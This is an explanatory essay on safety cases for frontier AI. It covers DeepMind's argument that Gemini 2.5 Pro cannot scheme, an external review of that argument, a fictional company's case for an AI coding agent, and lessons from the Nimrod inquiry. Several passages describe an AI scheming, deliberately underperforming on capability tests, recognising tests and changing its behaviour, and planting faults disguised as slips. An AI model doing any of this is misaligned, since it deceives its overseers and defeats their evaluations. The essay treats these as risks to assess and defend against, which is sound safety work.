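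Reducing the consequences of admitting doubt may help more. When Anthropic couldn't rule out danger from Opus 4, it had to run extra filters that inconvenienced some biologists, but it could still sell the model. If the only alternative had been to cancel the release, its staff would have been under much more pressure to conclude that the model was safe.

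## A safety case for an AI coding agent and the people who judge it

When a developer can't rule out danger, someone still has to decide on incomplete evidence. Many industries set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

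*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places like car factories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software, which would be faster and cheaper than having people write it. The agent might make mistakes, and it might also scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims the company doesn't share. The head of product development has to decide what to do about these risks.

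### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top-level claim, such as "this drone can fly safely in the current wind". It breaks that claim into smaller ones, with an argument for why they are enough to establish it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. For the drone, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. A counterexample shows that the system is unsafe. A defeater is usually weaker, and may only show that the argument hasn't ruled out an accident.

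RobotCorp's case follows Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users check that each step of the argument is logically valid, search for defeaters, and either answer each one or justify accepting the remaining risk. The goal is an "indefeasible" argument. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) explains that this means having considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. This is another "for all cases" claim, and failing to find more defeaters doesn't prove it. The standard is probably more useful as a target than as something anyone can show they have met.

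### DeepMind's argument from inability

RobotCorp had an existing safety case to start from. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They argued from inability, as developers do when they release a model because it is too weak to be dangerous. Their top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from its developer's. The argument has two premises:

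- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled people, and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

H requires (S and A); not (S and A); therefore not H.

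The argument is logically valid, and it only requires the model to lack one of the two abilities. Whether it succeeds depends on whether its premises are true. DeepMind supported the premise that harm requires both abilities with published research and its own reasoning about threats. It used tests on stand-in tasks to support its claim about which abilities the model lacks.

A team of six then spent about four person-months on an external review of the argument, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They found that the claim that an AI would need exceptional stealth rested on an analogy with employees. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill.

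The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike crash meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

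DeepMind's top-level claim covered severe harm of any kind, so both accidents are relevant to it even if, as DeepMind could reply, they are little evidence about scheming. A scheming agent could also plant a fault that looks like an ordinary slip. That would take some concealment, but probably much less than the most skilled saboteurs can manage.

The reviewers then asked how strongly the tests supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities. A test result is strong evidence for a claim if the result is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability fails a test 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability fails only 5 per cent of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 19. If a model with the ability fails on purpose 80 per cent of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by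 only about 1.2.

The reviewers considered such numbers too subjective to publish and gave their judgement in words. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and tools or accumulated context might make a deployed model more capable.

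Some terms were also unclear. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

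### RobotCorp changes the question

RobotCorp couldn't simply adopt this argument because it relies on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get when they buy the model. RobotCorp also has a much lower limit for unacceptable harm: a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

The team therefore kept the inability argument and added two other supports: physical limits that constrain the robots whatever the software does, and checks on the agent's code before it goes into a product. They also let only the product developers use the agent, so that it couldn't help write the company's safety tools. The revised case assumes that the agent may be misaligned.

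The new top-level claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The team divided this among harm from human malice, from scheming and from the agent's mistakes:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The limits can be added because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the team didn't finish dividing up the limit for scheming. It assigned the whole limit, 1 in 40,000, to harm through product code and left nothing for other harm the agent could do, such as interfering with the company's finance systems.

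The larger problem is that nobody derived the target of 1 in 10,000. EASA's targets for aircraft at least start from a historical accident rate. RobotCorp's target would allow a risk of about 0.4 per cent over ten years, and the case includes no explanation of why that is acceptable when a death is possible. RobotCorp also couldn't confirm the target by experience alone, because the 3/n bound would require 30,000 three-month periods, or 7,500 years, without unacceptable harm.

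The missing derivation is one of 18 defeaters that the team listed. The table shows six of them, with the team's own ratings.

| Defeater | Part of the case | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than anyone can respond | Safeguards | High |
| The safeguards on code may share a weakness | Safeguards | High |
| The model may recognise tests and change its behaviour | Inability | High |
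| Tools, memory and context may add abilities that the tests missed | Inability | High |
| Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Top-level claim | High |
| Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed confidence in it | Top-level claim | Moderate |

"Moderate" seems too low for the target, since the other limits in the case come from dividing it up.

Seventeen of the 18 defeaters remain unresolved. Eleven concern the inability argument, which the team expects to delete from the next version. That would leave six unresolved, but deleting a weak argument doesn't make the agent safer. The case would then depend on the new safeguards, and the team has no evidence for them yet. Most of the entries for that evidence are marked "to be gathered".

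The team therefore narrowed the decision. The head of product development would decide only whether to pay for building the safeguards and collecting the evidence, not whether to deploy the agent. Deployment remains undecided, and RobotCorp doesn't use the agent in the meantime. This was a sensible response to a case that nobody could complete, but the smaller decision also had a gap, because nobody had compared the cost of the safeguards with the value of faster programming.

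### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer true, because people write safety cases under time pressure and AI can produce coherent-looking documents that nobody has understood. A coding agent might even draft parts of the case for its own approval.

They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about the decision-maker instead of the machine. Its top-level claim is that this person understands enough to make this decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of another. (RobotCorp could also speed up programming by training its engineers or buying better conventional tools.) For each of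 these, the decision-maker has to reason about it, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. The proposed tests include:

- Write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line operator, who then has to answer basic questions about it.
- Predict the effects of six changes that an expert has kept secret until the test, such as halving the number of people available for oversight. At least five predictions must be right or well reasoned.
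- Find all the errors that an expert has planted in an analysis, without knowing how many there are.
- State what evidence would change the recommendation in either direction.

The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For RobotCorp, the internal architecture of Gemini was a harmless gap because only the model's behaviour mattered. The derivation of the 1 in 10,000 target was a serious gap because the list records that the decision-maker understood it "not at all" and that the decision depended on it. The decision-maker can fill a serious gap, rely on somebody else's understanding for stated reasons, or decline to decide.

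Four people, with two supervisors, tried the method over 12 weeks by playing the roles of expert and decision-maker. They mainly found that looking for gaps in understanding changed the design of the system as well as the decision. For example, comparing the case with official guidance on disloyal employees showed that the case left out ways in which the agent might influence staff or help an outsider access company data. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the case.

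They didn't run any of the tests, so it is unknown whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make better decisions. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on a technical director who relies on the safety engineers, and the paper leaves open how the executive could show that this trust is justified. The evidence for the method also comes from people close to it. Bloomfield helped develop both Assurance 2.0 and the test of understanding, and took part in the DeepMind review and the RobotCorp trial.

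### The view from established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object that frontier AI developers have taken the term "safety case" from older industries but left out much of the method. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one part of that work. In safety cases for AI, developers mostly examine a finished model and treat their failure to find anything wrong with it as grounds for certifying it as safe.

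The alternative is to start with a list of hazards and follow each one from early design until the system goes out of use. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the developer would look at the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards. A named "risk owner" would then have to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its authors already believed.

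RobotCorp's case meets some of these demands. The team traced the ways code could hurt someone, and approval would apply only to one version of the model with particular software and permissions. But RobotCorp, as a customer, can't describe how Google trained Gemini. Makers of components for cars and railways supply safety documents that their customers can build on, and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. They say no frontier developer does so yet.

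The critique is persuasive about what is missing, but less persuasive about how much the older methods would help. Feakins and colleagues' own example is an outline based on published research, and they expect many numerical methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI. A developer who documented every stage of training would have more evidence than one who only tested the finished model, but might still be unable to show that the model won't scheme.

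### Three jobs for human judgement

In a decision like RobotCorp's, people choose the specification, accept that a model fits the world, and may also decide what to do with undecided systems.

Choosing the specification means deciding what harm is unacceptable and how likely that harm is allowed to be. No proof can establish that $10 million is the right limit, or that the limit for deaths should be the same for employees and customers.

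Every safety proof depends on conditions it doesn't prove, and one of them is that its model fits the world. At RobotCorp, someone has to accept that workers will behave around the robots as the rules assume, and that the physical limits in the drawings match those on the factory floor. Measurements help, but a person still has to decide when there are enough of them.

Somebody has to do both of these jobs even if a machine checks every proof. Default-deny rejects every undecided case, so a person needs to judge those cases only if somebody wants to approve some of them.

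The hypothetical assessor described earlier received 1,000 systems. It certified 540 of the 900 safe ones and left 360 safe and 30 unsafe systems undecided. Suppose an expert panel reviews those 390 and approves 90 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones.

| Policy for undecided systems | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 540 | 0 | 60% |
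| Let the panel decide | 864 | 6 | 96% |
| Approve them all | 900 | 30 | 100% |

The panel does well. It recovers most of the lost coverage, and only one in 145 approved systems is unsafe, compared with one in 31 if everything undecided goes through. But the procedure as a whole is no longer sound. Better experts would reduce the number of mistakes without restoring the guarantee. Even if they caught each unsafe system with a probability of 99 per cent, independently, the chance of approving at least one of the 30 would be

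1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

This may still be worthwhile if the possible harm is modest and the systems are useful. But it relies on the panel's judgement, which could be wrong, so whoever makes the decision should weigh the benefits and harms as in any other release decision and not call the result a certificate.

If a person instead supplies a proof, a sound checker doesn't have to trust that person, as with proof-carrying code. The system therefore joins the certified class without weakening soundness.

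A person who can only reject systems can't make the assessment unsound either. If every system in the certified class is safe, every system left after a veto is also safe. Giving people a veto therefore needs little justification, but letting them approve systems the assessor hasn't certified needs much more.

### Can people see what a formal system can't?

One possible justification is that people can recognise truths that no formal system can prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued for this in 1961 using Gödel's theorem, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. For any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". F can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see that G is true even though F can't prove it, so human minds must be more than formal systems. If they were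 right, a person might correctly approve an AI system that every formal assessor has to leave undecided.

The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that people can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent, and perhaps nobody knows this when F is complicated. If a human mind were equivalent to some formal system, that system would be very complicated, and the person would have no obvious way of telling that it was consistent, given that people contradict themselves.

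The same reply applies to Pérez-Acle's program q, the safe program that a given certifier cannot certify. People can see that q is safe only if they know that the certifier is sound, and another program given that assumption could also deduce that q is safe.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would matter little to RobotCorp, because seeing that a carefully constructed sentence of arithmetic is true is very different from judging whether a coding agent will sabotage a robot. How reliably people can judge this is an empirical question, and some of the evidence suggests they do it poorly.

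### How well people judge safety cases

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined what had gone wrong with the aircraft's safety case.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the case with a team from the Ministry of Defence. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that they signed off the case during a PowerPoint session, with 40 per cent of the risks not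 properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. Hardly any of the engineers and crew at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed.

This is a single case, investigated because of a disaster, so it can't show how often people approve bad safety cases. But Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally, including a habit of arguing that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be dangerous. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good.

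The engineer Nancy Leveson made a related criticism of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term to mean an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identified. People who have to write a safety case may look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other objections to safety cases but consider this one credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without the bias.

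Leveson also claims, less convincingly, that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singles out this statement. Offshore oil is dangerous work anyway, and Britain began to require safety cases there in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Accidents may therefore have led to the safety cases, and the comparison alone can't show that safety cases made anything worse.

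There is less direct evidence about how well reviewers find faults. In the DeepMind review, each of the six members first read the case alone. Together they noticed many of the problems that later took weeks to work out in detail, and members with more experience in AI and safety assurance found more. This suggests that expertise matters and that several independent readers are better than one. But six people reading one document is a very small sample, and nobody knew in advance how many faults there were to find. Two members also tried to weigh the test evidence formally, and found that the exercise helped their own thinking but that the results were of little use.

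AI can help with some of this work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed safety cases. The models could point out possible problems or speed up a review, but they couldn't replace human experts. The experiment is a year old, and current models would probably do better. But if RobotCorp used a model from the same family as its coding agent, both might miss the same problems.

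### Independent review, recorded doubts and the right to refuse

The DeepMind review is good evidence that outsiders can find important problems, even without much help from the developer. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which is how Leveson recommends countering the authors' bias. The review took about four person-months of work, which costs little compared with a frontier model, but three months is a long time for a company in a hurry to release one.

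But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An outside reviewer adds little if they read the wrong documents or if nobody has to answer their objections. The DeepMind reviewers said that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Reviewers need enough access to do this, and enough authority that developers must act on a rejection.

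Recording doubts also seems to help. RobotCorp's list of defeaters led the team to change both the system and the decision. But Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and concluded that the handling of defeaters is mostly improvised and poorly documented. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, why it matters, what has been done about it and what risk remains. They have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't yet studied whether the cards help users.

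Recording doubts about a safety case is useful only if they can affect the outcome. DeepMind listed ways its argument could fail but still concluded that it would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk. The Nimrod's engineers also left many risks open, and the people in charge signed off on the safety case anyway.

Barrett and colleagues' method also lets decision-makers decline to decide if they find their own understanding insufficient. Under default-deny, this keeps the system out of use. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the Nimrod inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for the airworthiness of military aircraft, as Haddon-Cave noted in *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement welcoming the response. An authority outside the chain of command can refuse an aircraft more easily than an officer whose unit needs it. The new authority's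 effect on accidents is harder to establish, since the ministry changed many other things at the same time.

There is even less evidence for a right to refuse in AI. The head of product development at RobotCorp was a role in an exercise, with no customers waiting and no bonus at stake, so the trial can't show what a real manager would do. One team member also worried that RobotCorp might face the same decision indefinitely. If tests can never rule out that a model is hiding its abilities, the company could keep paying for more evidence until someone either gives up on the agent or approves it despite the doubt.
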